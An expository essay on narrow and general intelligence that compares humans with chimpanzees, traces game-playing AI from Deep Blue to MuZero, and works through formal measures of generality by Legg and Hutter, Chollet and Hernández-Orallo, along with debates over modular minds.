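# Narrow and general intelligence, and the step from chimpanzees to humans

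## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and what humans do that chimpanzees do not

An intelligence is narrow if it handles one kind of problem or a few, and general if it can learn to handle many. Humans are the usual example of general intelligence. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares humans with bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither does the other's work, whereas a human can learn to do both by watching them. The chapter adds that people have walked on the Moon, although their ancestors never faced a problem resembling vacuum. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans with a falcon and a whale. A peregrine falcon can dive through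 the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but either would die in the other's element. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

Natural selection cannot have directly prepared humans for any of this. Our ancestors had no rockets, so none of them left more children by being good at rocketry, and making a spear was about the hardest engineering problem most of them ever faced. Whatever abilities selection did favour also work on problems very different from the ones that first made them useful.

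Chimpanzees make this puzzling because they differ only slightly from humans in their genes. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) puts their brains at roughly a third the size of human ones. That is a real difference, but hardly anyone would have predicted from it that humans would build moon rockets and chimpanzees would not. Many animals learn, including chimpanzees, some wild groups of which crack nuts with stones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the human ability unique among living things, and the example supports this only in the sense that no other animal learns nearly as many things as humans do, or things so remote from anything its ancestors did.

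A *domain* is a class of problems that share their objects and rules, such as chess, navigation or toolmaking. *Narrow intelligence* is competence in one or a few domains, with little ability to learn others. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems in many domains, including ones for which neither natural selection nor a designer prepared the agent (any animal or machine that acts towards goals). It differs from psychology's general factor, or *g*, which describes statistically the tendency of individuals who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

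The definitions don't specify how finely to divide domains. Chess may be its own domain or part of a larger domain of board games, and someone who prefers the larger domain will count more agents as narrow. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, only the rough idea that a more general mind can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, and that none of the formal measures researchers have proposed has settled the matter. This imprecision matters little when comparing a human with a bee, but it matters more in close cases.

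### How much an agent knows and how much it can learn

People who call a mind "general" may mean its *breadth of competence*, which is how many domains it already performs well in, or its *breadth of learning*, which is how many new domains it can learn to perform well in and how much experience that takes.

Two drivers who have just moved to a new town show the difference. Alice memorises each route separately. To reach the hardware store, she turns left on Third Street, left again at the second stoplight, and right into the car park two blocks later. She learns the routes to the grocery store and her office the same way. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it. After a week, each can reach the same three places. Their competence is equally broad at this point, and Alice may well be quicker, since Beth has to stop and plan. But if they both need to drive to the hospital, Beth can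 work out a route, while Alice has to learn one from scratch. Beth could also find a route that avoids the rush hour, or make a fair attempt at laying out the streets of another town.

If Anyone Builds It uses the story of the two drivers to advise judging generality by how much a mind learns rather than by how much it knows. The advice fits humans. No distant ancestor worked with skyscrapers, so the knowledge of how to build one cannot be in the genes, and people have to learn it. A newborn human can do much less than an adult chimpanzee, so anyone who thinks the baby is the more general of the two is judging by how much each can learn. A computer that stored a thousand unrelated programs, each good at one task, could do many things but could not learn new ones.

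The map Beth learned is useless in the next town. If she moves again, she takes with her the habit of learning maps, which is more general than any map she has learned with it. So it is always worth asking whether somebody is praising the thing learned or the way of learning it. The two are hard to separate in animals but easy to separate in computer programs, because the makers write down what they built in and what the program had to learn.

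### What was general in the game programs

Four game-playing programs from 1997 to 2019 were each more general than the one before. The series is still a clear illustration of increasing generality, though it is long out of date as a record of what computers can do.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, could only play chess, partly because of its hardware. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a system with 480 purpose-built chess chips, each of which generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits arranged like a chessboard. The chips scored positions by about 8,000 features, including king safety, pawn structure and a rook on the seventh rank. The engineers could adjust the weight of a feature but could not add one to a finished chip. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, they studied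 its weaknesses and designed a new chip, so the engineers did much of the learning. Deep Blue could not play even checkers, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky note, and it could not have learned to by practising.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It too could play only one game, Go, but it learned its skill differently. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable weights) to judge positions and propose moves. The networks learned to do this from the games of human experts and then from self-play.

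With AlphaZero, DeepMind removed the human games and also the techniques that only suited Go. For example, the earlier program had exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated. This isn't true of chess, so AlphaZero didn't use it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and began with random play. It overtook a champion chess program after four hours of training, a champion shogi program in under two, and the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee after eight. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised processors were generating practice games at once. The algorithm, the network design and nearly all the settings were the same for the three games, but DeepMind "trained a separate instance of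 AlphaZero for each game."

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules. It could see which moves were legal in the current position, but to look ahead it had to rely on its own learned model of how the game would respond. The model predicted only what planning needs: which move to favour, how well the game was likely to turn out, and the immediate reward. MuZero matched AlphaZero's level at the three board games, and the same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games. Its median score on the Atari games was about 2,041, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. However, it scored below the human testers in six of the 57, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0 points and the testers averaged about 4,750.

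The algorithm behind AlphaGo needed AlphaZero's changes to play chess well and MuZero's to play Atari games well. *If Anyone Builds It* overlooks these changes when it credits the original algorithm with excellence at both. Its broader claim that some methods of learning are much more general than others still holds.

In each case the learning method was general, but the trained players stayed narrow. Schrittwieser and colleagues list their hardware for each board game and each Atari game because each one was a fresh training run. The finished networks also differ in shape. The one for Go works on a 19-by-19 grid and the one for shogi on a 9-by-9 grid with its own code for moves, so the shogi player cannot take in a Go position. People also had to devise the codes for moves. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on these methods, describes the history as progress from narrow towards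 "somewhat more general intelligence", and the qualifier "somewhat" seems right.

A person who learns chess and then Go uses one brain for both, remembers both, and brings to Go whatever carries over from chess, such as the habit of asking what the opponent wants. AlphaZero, by contrast, started learning each game from random weights. Breadth of learning also includes how much experience the learner needs. A more data-efficient version of MuZero used 200 million frames of play per Atari game, which is more than 900 hours at normal speed.

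Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, and each is a specialist. A general process can keep producing specialists indefinitely, so the fact that natural selection also produced humans, who are general learners, needs explaining.

### What "general" does not imply

Generality and skill are different properties. Deep Blue played better chess than any human but was about as narrow as an agent can be. A mind that could learn as many domains as a human, but more slowly and never as well, would be general but not very intelligent by human standards. People tend to treat "general" and "as capable as a human" as the same idea because, for most of history, humans were the only very general learners anyone could study. But humans also have many specialized adaptations for walking, throwing and outguessing one another, and it is not obvious that a general learner needs any of them.

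An intelligence can be general without being able to solve everything. *Universal intelligence*, the ability to learn or solve everything that can be learned or computed, is a theoretical limit that humans are nowhere near. For example, they cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least not in the time a game allows. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* places human minds on two scales. Humans can solve by far the widest range of problems of any primate, but their capacity is limited on an absolute scale that runs from zero to whatever physics permits.

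Bostrom and Yudkowsky say it is debatable whether human intelligence is "truly general", since people are better at some mental tasks than at others. Under the definitions used here, that unevenness counts only against calling humans universal, not against calling them general. No one could meet the standard of universality. Someone who locks a file with a long random number can unlock it, for example, but no outsider, however intelligent, can do so by thought alone. The gap between a species that builds telescopes and one that does not can still be remarkable, even though neither is universal.

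### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the human step often slide between three questions.

- Does generality come in degrees?
- Did the outcome jump between apes and humans, the outcome being what each species can learn, make and do?
- Did the underlying change jump, in the brain or in the way it works?

The game programs show that generality comes in degrees, at least for learning methods. AlphaZero's method covered more games than Deep Blue's design did, and MuZero's covered more than AlphaZero's. But something that comes in degrees can still increase suddenly, so these programs don't show whether generality rose gradually or in a leap in the human lineage.

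The other two questions can have different answers because of *threshold effects*, in which a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity causes a large change in outcome. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives an example. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal must hold at least four items in memory. If memory grows along some lineage from two items to three, the animals still can't recognise the pattern, but an equally small increase from three to four lets them do so. An observer who saw only the test results would report a new faculty, even though memory had grown by just one item.

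A *discontinuity* is a break in the underlying quantity or mechanism itself, such as a faculty with no precursor. Its effects may not be visible at once. If an ancestor acquired a wholly new mental operation but for a long time used it mostly for things that leave no lasting trace, its stone tools would look much like its parents'. Moon rockets are evidence that human outcomes are very different from those of chimpanzees, but they are not enough to tell whether the difference came from a threshold effect or a discontinuity, so they don't establish that humans have a new faculty. Similarly, the likeness of ape and human brains is evidence about the mechanism and doesn't rule out a jump in outcome.

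The main views differ on what set humans apart from chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, hold that humans gained more of a capacity other animals already had. Information capacity is how much information a mind can hold and pass between its parts in a given time. Rival theories hold that a single cognitive change set humans apart by giving them a new kind of thinking. Piantadosi, who opposes these theories, calls them "silver bullet" theories, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the biological anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human brilliance to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and techniques that communities build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

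The three can mix. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, judge that human cognitive uniqueness "remains poorly understood". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws on their review to raise another possibility, that every human mental trait might exist in some other species and only the combination is unique to humans. In that case, the outcome could have changed enormously without any new trait.

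## How generality can be defined and measured

Researchers have proposed several formulas for ranking agents that can each do things the others can't, and they disagree about what deserves a high score. But anyone who writes a formula has to decide questions that ordinary talk leaves vague, such as whether solving a hard problem should count for more than solving an easy one.

### A score summed over all environments

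The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) then stated that definition mathematically.

Legg and Hutter define an environment as anything that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Examples include a chess opponent, a maze and a game of guessing how coins will land. Rewards stand in for goals because a tester cannot explain a task to an unfamiliar machine, just as an animal trainer cannot explain one to a rat and uses food instead. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards add up to at most 1, however long the agent keeps going. An agent's expected total reward in any of these environments therefore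 lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so no one can weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the series, also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58. Test designers count 58 as wrong, although nothing in the series rules it out, because they treat a preference for the simpler pattern as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter chose their weighting so that agents with this preference would do well on average.

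They measure the complexity of an environment by K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over all the environments, K is the complexity of each one, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there.

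Suppose an agent plays perfectly in one environment with K = 2, which has a weight of 1/4, and earns nothing elsewhere. It scores 1/4. A second agent plays perfectly in eight environments with K = 5, each with a weight of 1/32, and scores 8 × 1/32 = 1/4. A third earns half the possible reward in four environments with K = 3, each with a weight of 1/8, and scores 4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/4. The measure combines breadth and skill into one number, so no one could tell these agents apart by their scores alone.

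Legg and Hutter nevertheless expect general agents to score higher, because no single complex environment has much weight. At K = 20 the weight is already below one millionth. They compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it would pick up regularities in many simple environments where Deep Blue would do nothing useful, so it gets the higher score. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still. It can master a game that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", while the simpler learner can't because that learner doesn't connect its present action with its previous one. A learner that also plans two steps ahead ranks above both.

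AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer could do the calculation. The scale below it is continuous, and no score marks the point at which an agent becomes general. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall, but suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is devoted to the human senses.

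Legg and Hutter's measure reflects competence more than learning. They say they don't care what goes on inside an agent, and it gets the same credit for a reward whether it learned how to get it or had the knowledge built in. A slow learner scores lower only because it collects less reward while learning.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the measure for giving very high weight to the simplest problems. An agent with ready-made responses to a handful of those could score respectably without being a good learner, despite the sheer number of environments. The same thesis objects that the weights depend on complexity when they ought to depend on difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an environment that is complex but easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They reply that Occam's razor concerns how complex a hypothesis is,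 not how hard it is to act well. That is a fair defence of the weights as a guide to rational guessing, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure ability.

No one can compute the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for anything. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by the length of the program. The result still depends on the programming language, or strictly on the machine that runs the programs. Changing the language changes every K by no more than some fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change a ranking. If the specialist's environment takes 4 bits in another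 language and the eight others still take 5, the specialist's score falls to 1/16 while the agent with eight skills keeps its 1/4. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents and reasonable languages, but concede that they have no elegant solution. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". It also treats the Legg–Hutter score as one of a family of measures in which each environment can have any nonnegative weight.

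### Why equal weights don't help

A measure of generality has to give some problems more weight than others, because treating all problems alike would give every algorithm the same score. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. As the AI researcher François Chollet explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem equally likely.

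For example, suppose four boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a prize or is empty, which makes 16 possible arrangements. Carol and Dan may each open two boxes, and both start with box 2. If Carol finds a prize there, she opens box 1, next to it. If she doesn't, she opens box 4, which is farther away. Dan does the opposite, opening box 4 after a prize and box 1 after an empty box. When all 16 arrangements are equally likely, each of them finds one prize on average. Any other rule for choosing two boxes gives the same average, because the contents of one box give no information about the contents of another.

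Now suppose there are always two prizes, and they always lie side by side. Only three arrangements are left, and Carol averages 4/3 prizes across them while Dan averages 2/3. If the two prizes never lie side by side, there are again three arrangements but the averages are reversed, so how well Carol's rule does depends on how the prizes are arranged.

The theorem implies that no agent can beat its rivals, or even chance, across all conceivable problems counted equally, because whatever it gains on some problems it must lose on others. AIXI is exempt from this limit only because Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. Its optimality depends on that choice, and an agent that expected complicated patterns would do better if the weights favoured them.

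But the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence. Real-world problems are far from a fair sample of all conceivable ones, most of which have no pattern to learn. Chollet points out that the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. For example, objects persist, and what happens at one place and time is usually connected with what happens nearby. A learner that assumes these things can use them in navigation and toolmaking, and in many problems its ancestors never met. Chollet argues that people likewise learn efficiently because of their innate assumptions about the world, since nobody can learn anything from data without assuming something about it.

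Humans do no better than random guessing when performance is averaged over every possible problem, which seems a good reason to judge generality by some other standard.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's own proposal starts from the view that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a machine's makers can produce it by writing in their own knowledge of a task or by supplying unlimited practice. His extreme case is a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with the right response, and treats any new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With enough examples it could play any video game, yet it would be no closer to handling anything else. A real case is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more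 than 100. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Of two systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up with more skill. In outline, each task contributes

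value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the score is the average over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. If a task could be learned through many different courses of training, the formula weights each course by its probability.

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that performs the task well enough, which he treats as a fixed amount of information. *Priors* are the fraction of this information the system had before training. *Experience* is the fraction it received in training, counting only what was relevant and still new to it. Information that a slow learner has to receive three times counts three times. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction still missing from the untrained system and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right, combined. It is zero if that program also works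 after training.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task, and value times skill is 1 for each. A quick learner has priors of 0.2, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slow learner is the same except that it needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Engineers have built most of the solution into the third system, which has priors of 0.9 and experience of 0.1. At most a tenth of the solution can still be missing at the start, so let the generalisation difficulty be 0.05. The third system then scores 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.05. Legg and Hutter's measure would give all three the same credit if they collected the same rewards.

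Chollet measures learning on a continuous scale. Each task still has a threshold, because somebody must decide how much skill counts as solving it. Chollet calls both this threshold and the value that the formula attaches to each task subjective. If an examiner raises the threshold, some tasks no longer count as ones the system can learn, even though the system hasn't changed.

The formula averages scores across tasks, so it doesn't necessarily reward breadth. If each system is judged only on the tasks it can learn, one that learns a single task very efficiently could outscore one that learns a thousand fairly efficiently. The comparison is fair only when both systems face the same list of tasks and score zero on those they can't learn, and the result then depends on which tasks are on the list.

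Like the Legg–Hutter score, Chollet's formula for generalisation difficulty relies on shortest programs, which nobody has a general method of finding. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), engineers at the company Maya Labs, proposed the "g-index" to get round this problem. They complain that Chollet offers no quantitative measure of generalisation difficulty, which is a little harsh, since he does give a formula, though not one that a tester could use. They express every task as a program built by connecting ready-made blocks, and estimate a task's difficulty by how much its program differs from the programs the system trained on. People can actually calculate the g-index, but the tasks must fit a format in which loops and recursion are awkward, and somebody has to supply a model answer for each one.

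### Levels of generality

Alongside the formula, Chollet sorts systems informally into levels by how far they can stray from what they have already met.

- With no generalisation, nothing the system handles is ever new. An example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position.
- Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task. A program that has studied many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs that it hasn't seen before.
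- Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the makers didn't foresee. A household robot would need it to walk into a kitchen it had never seen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. Humans are Chollet's example, and he allows that other intelligent species may qualify.

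He mentions universality as a possible further level, where an agent could handle any task that can practically be tackled in our universe, but he doesn't think it's a reasonable goal.

Developers can make these levels hard to tell apart, so Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. For example, a developer might write a program with a separate rule for each of fifty puzzles. Every puzzle is new to the program when it runs, but the developer had already seen them all and did the generalising.

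The levels of generalisation distinguish between the two drivers described earlier. Alice doesn't generalise at all. Beth's map gives her local generalisation, and her habit of learning maps comes closer to broad generalisation. A simple division into narrow and general would class both women as narrow, because neither has shown any ability beyond navigation.

Adding more levels doesn't remove the difficulty, however. A household robot that improves a little every month will one day pass from "local" to "broad", and an observer who saw only the labels would think something important had happened that day. Levels are convenient for discussion, but a change of level is poor evidence of a sudden improvement.

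Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum, not something that a system either has or lacks. A system's place on the spectrum depends on how wide its scope is, how efficiently it turns priors and experience into skill within that scope, and how hard it is to generalise to the tasks there. He argues that the scope has to be a human one, because the relative value of different scopes is subjective and people would hardly recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities didn't overlap with theirs at all. He adds that tasks that matter to humans are the only ones anybody can meaningfully assess at present. So by "generality" he means extreme generalisation over the tasks and domains of human experience, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of placing every agent on one absolute scale.

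His argument shows that someone has to choose a scope, but not that the scope must always be human. A human scope makes sense for engineers building machines to be useful to people. But in a comparison of humans with chimpanzees, it comes close to assuming the answer, because tasks taken from human life would favour humans. Legg and Hutter discuss this danger in testing animal intelligence. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a tester who used only pictures and sounds would underrate them. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by defining the range of problems by computation rather than by the interests of any species. However, nobody can compute the resulting score, and the problems it covers mostly have little to do with the life of any animal.

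### Generality apart from capability

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo measures breadth and skill separately. His working notes, *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), begin with two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. The first scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the second scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the other. The first looks more general, but measuring generality by how little an agent's scores vary assumes that the tasks are equally hard. If the task the second agent failed was far harder than the rest, the failure is not a sign of specialisation, because any agent with limits would be expected to do worse on harder tasks.

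Hernández-Orallo therefore arranges tasks by difficulty and looks at how an agent's success falls as difficulty rises. A fully general agent, on his account, solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. A specialist solves some very hard problems and fails some very easy ones. Here are two small agents, with difficulty running from 0 to 4:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Share agent A solves | Share agent B solves |
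|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 to 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 50% |

*Capability* is the area under the curve of success against difficulty:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

where ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. For A this is 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 2, and for B it is 4 × 0.5, which is also 2.

*Generality* depends on how tightly the agent's successes crowd towards the easy end. To calculate it, one first works out

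m = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

which is larger when more of the successes are at high difficulties. The *spread* is √(2m − capability²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. With the middle of each band standing for its difficulty, A has m = 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.75 + 2.5 × 0.25 = 2.25. Its spread is √(4.5 − 4), or about 0.71, and its generality is about 1.41. For B, m = 4, the spread is √(8 − 4) = 2, and generality is 0.5. The agents are equally capable, but A is nearly three times as general. If A solved every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it, its spread would be zero and its generality infinite.

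B might be an agent that solves every task in half of all subjects and none in the rest. The formula can detect this without a list of subjects, because B fails even easy tasks in the subjects it doesn't know. A's performance is also easier to predict, since a task's difficulty is a good guide to whether A will solve it but doesn't help predict whether B will.

Both measures are continuous, with no cut-off. An agent can gain capability without losing generality. Two of the example curves in Hernández-Orallo's notes have the same generality, 3.98, but capabilities of 10.50 and 14.51. The results depend on the scale of difficulty. Switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve, and therefore the agent's capability. So far, researchers have used the two measures to describe competence. The measures could describe learning if the tasks were lessons, graded by how much exploration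 or teaching each one allows, but researchers have yet to do this.

Hernández-Orallo also suggests why evolution might favour general minds. If an animal may face any of three equally likely and equally rewarding situations, two easy and one hard, a brain of limited size does better by mastering the two easy ones than by mastering only the hard one. The argument holds under these assumptions, but real situations are seldom equally likely. Bees, for example, encounter many flowers and no dams, and selection has shaped them accordingly.

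Tests on humans, other animals and computer programs have used a version of generality that runs from −1 to +1. An agent like B, with the same success rate at every difficulty, gets 0. On 23 mazes, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero, meaning that they did worse on the easier mazes. On puzzles where the task is to continue a series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetical patterns in the letters were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series with such patterns but missed easy series of other kinds. Ten rats that had to tell new odours from up to 72 they had smelled before scored close to zero, because their success hardly depended on how many odours they had to remember.

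One experiment tested humans, macaque monkeys and six image-recognition networks on identifying an object from a distorted picture shown for a tenth of a second. Humans were the most capable and the most general. Humans and monkeys were consistently better than the networks at the easiest pictures. On a different test, built from simple computer-generated environments, the machines were more general than the humans.

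Humans tended to be more general than the other animals tested and the programs of the time, which are now old. This is weak evidence about the step from chimpanzees to humans, because each figure describes only how evenly an agent performs within one kind of test. A person's score for mazes does not show whether she can also learn chess or toolmaking. The scores of 0.31 for mazes and 0.45 for letters cannot be meaningfully compared either, because each test had its own scale of difficulty. The more durable finding is that capability and generality can vary independently. Among the 496 people who did the mazes, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

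Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, holds that intelligence is open-ended and that no number or list of numbers can capture it, although people can measure particular aspects, such as skill at achieving goals. If he is right, sometimes neither of two agents is more intelligent overall. Researchers could still compare two such agents one task at a time, recording what each agent learned and how much practice it needed.

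### How to count domains

None of these measures includes an agreed way to count domains. Hernández-Orallo's method needs only a scale of difficulty, but its results still depend on which tasks the examiner chooses. If agent B knows half the subjects, and the examiner takes three quarters of the questions at every difficulty from those subjects, B's success rate rises from 50% to 75%. Its capability rises from 2 to 3 and its generality from 0.5 to about 0.58, although it has learned nothing. Similarly, an examiner who adds ten variants of a board game to Chollet's list of tasks raises the average of any system that learns board games well. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the variants are separate environments, each with its own weight, and the weights depend on the programming language.

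How domains are counted also affects whether progress looks gradual or sudden. Imagine a lineage of animals whose memory grows from one item to twelve, one item at a time, while nothing else about them changes. There are twelve kinds of problem. The first needs a memory of one item, the second two, and so on. Someone who treats each kind of problem as a domain will see steady progress, with one new domain for each new item.

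A second observer prefers larger domains, each made up of four neighbouring kinds of problem, and credits the animals with a domain only once they can solve all four. The animals then have one domain when their memory reaches four items, and seem to make no progress until it reaches eight. A third observer notices that the problem needing seven items is toolmaking, and that it covers a hundred different tools, each made with its own rules and materials, so she counts a hundred domains where the first observer counted one.

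| Memory, in items | Each kind of problem is a domain | Four kinds make a domain | Each tool is a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 106 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 107 |

All three observers describe the same animals. In the last column, breadth increases more than seventeenfold as memory grows from six items to seven, but there is no such jump in the column beside it.

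The leap in the last column may be real. An animal with a memory of seven items can make a hundred tools that its parents couldn't, and that matters to anyone interested in tools. But the leap is a threshold effect and doesn't indicate a new faculty.

Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees have the same problem. If rocketry, chess, surgery and every other craft count as separate domains, humans have thousands of domains and chimpanzees have a few. If all of these count as one domain, "things people learn from other people", the gap is much smaller, even though human abilities are the same. There may be no correct count, because how finely to divide activities depends partly on what one wants to know. But anyone who claims that breadth jumped between apes and humans can at least explain how they counted and check whether other reasonable ways of counting also show a jump.

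## Whether human intelligence is specialised, general or universal

By most counts, humans can learn far more domains than chimpanzees can. Some researchers nevertheless deny that human intelligence is general, and see humans as specialists with a wide speciality. Others find "general" too weak, because they think humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can. The two camps often use the same words to mean different things, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree.

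### A mind made of special tools

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby helped to found evolutionary psychology. Their chapter *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* starts from the idea that evolution designed the brain's machinery, so understanding how evolution builds organisms helps explain how that machinery works. *Massively modular minds* (Samuels, 2000) sets out the strong form of the resulting view, that the mind consists largely, perhaps entirely, of innate mechanisms called modules. On this view, selection shaped each module to handle a particular problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors met again and again, such as recognising faces, learning a grammar or spotting cheats. Humans would then be able to do many things because they have many modules, much as a penknife with more blades does more jobs.

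Dedicated mechanisms tend to do their jobs better than general ones. A child who learned about cliffs by trial and error, the way she learns about food, wouldn't live long. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, quote Cosmides and Tooby (2002) on general mechanisms: "They achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude."

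Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not find the actions it needs to survive. Suppose a newborn animal can do any of ten things at each moment, and getting a meal takes the right twelve in a row. There are a trillion possible sequences, and trying them all at one a second would take more than 30,000 years. They call this a combinatorial explosion. The animal needs innate guidance about which problems matter and which few actions are worth trying.

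Their last argument is that a complex adaptation takes many generations to build, so only problems that keep recurring over that time can shape it. Selection cannot act on a problem that nobody has met before.

The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald agree that humans could not have evolved as purely general problem-solvers, and that modules are the best solution to stable problems such as the three-dimensional layout of space. But they think motives can prevent the combinatorial explosion. A hungry child repeats what has fed her before, copies other people or makes a plan, so her search for food isn't random. She knows it has worked when she feels full. Selection has fixed the goal but not the means, so it can favour any mechanism that finds food, however general.

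The argument from recurrence also has a gap. Animals can repeatedly meet new problems even if no particular one recurs, and selection can favour a mechanism for coping with them. Chiappe and MacDonald point out that over the past million years Europe swung repeatedly and unpredictably between moist forest and cold steppe, and that some shifts between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. They also describe ravens that reached meat hanging from a perch on a long string by repeatedly pulling the string up with the beak and holding it down with a foot. Ravens had no evolutionary history with this problem, and those that solved it did so soon after first seeing it, without gradual trial and error.

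The breadth of human learning is an even harder problem for the strong modular view. Each module covers only its own domain, such as faces or grammar, yet people can learn rocketry, which is too recent for humans to have evolved a module for it. A defender of the view could plausibly say that people combine old modules in new ways, but then whatever combines them is a general mechanism.

Whether human intelligence is specialised or general depends largely on what counts as a module. Chiappe and MacDonald use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict sense, in which a module handles one kind of input, works fast and unconsciously, and can't freely draw on information from the rest of the mind. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby, in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, trace the word to artificial intelligence, where it first meant only a mechanism organised to perform a particular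 function. In that loose sense, a memory store is a module, just as the lungs are a specialised organ. But a specialised part can serve many activities, as the lungs do in running, swimming and playing the trumpet. A mind whose parts each have one job can therefore still be a general learner if nearly every domain requires those jobs, such as remembering things and sorting them into categories.

### Problems that humans cannot see

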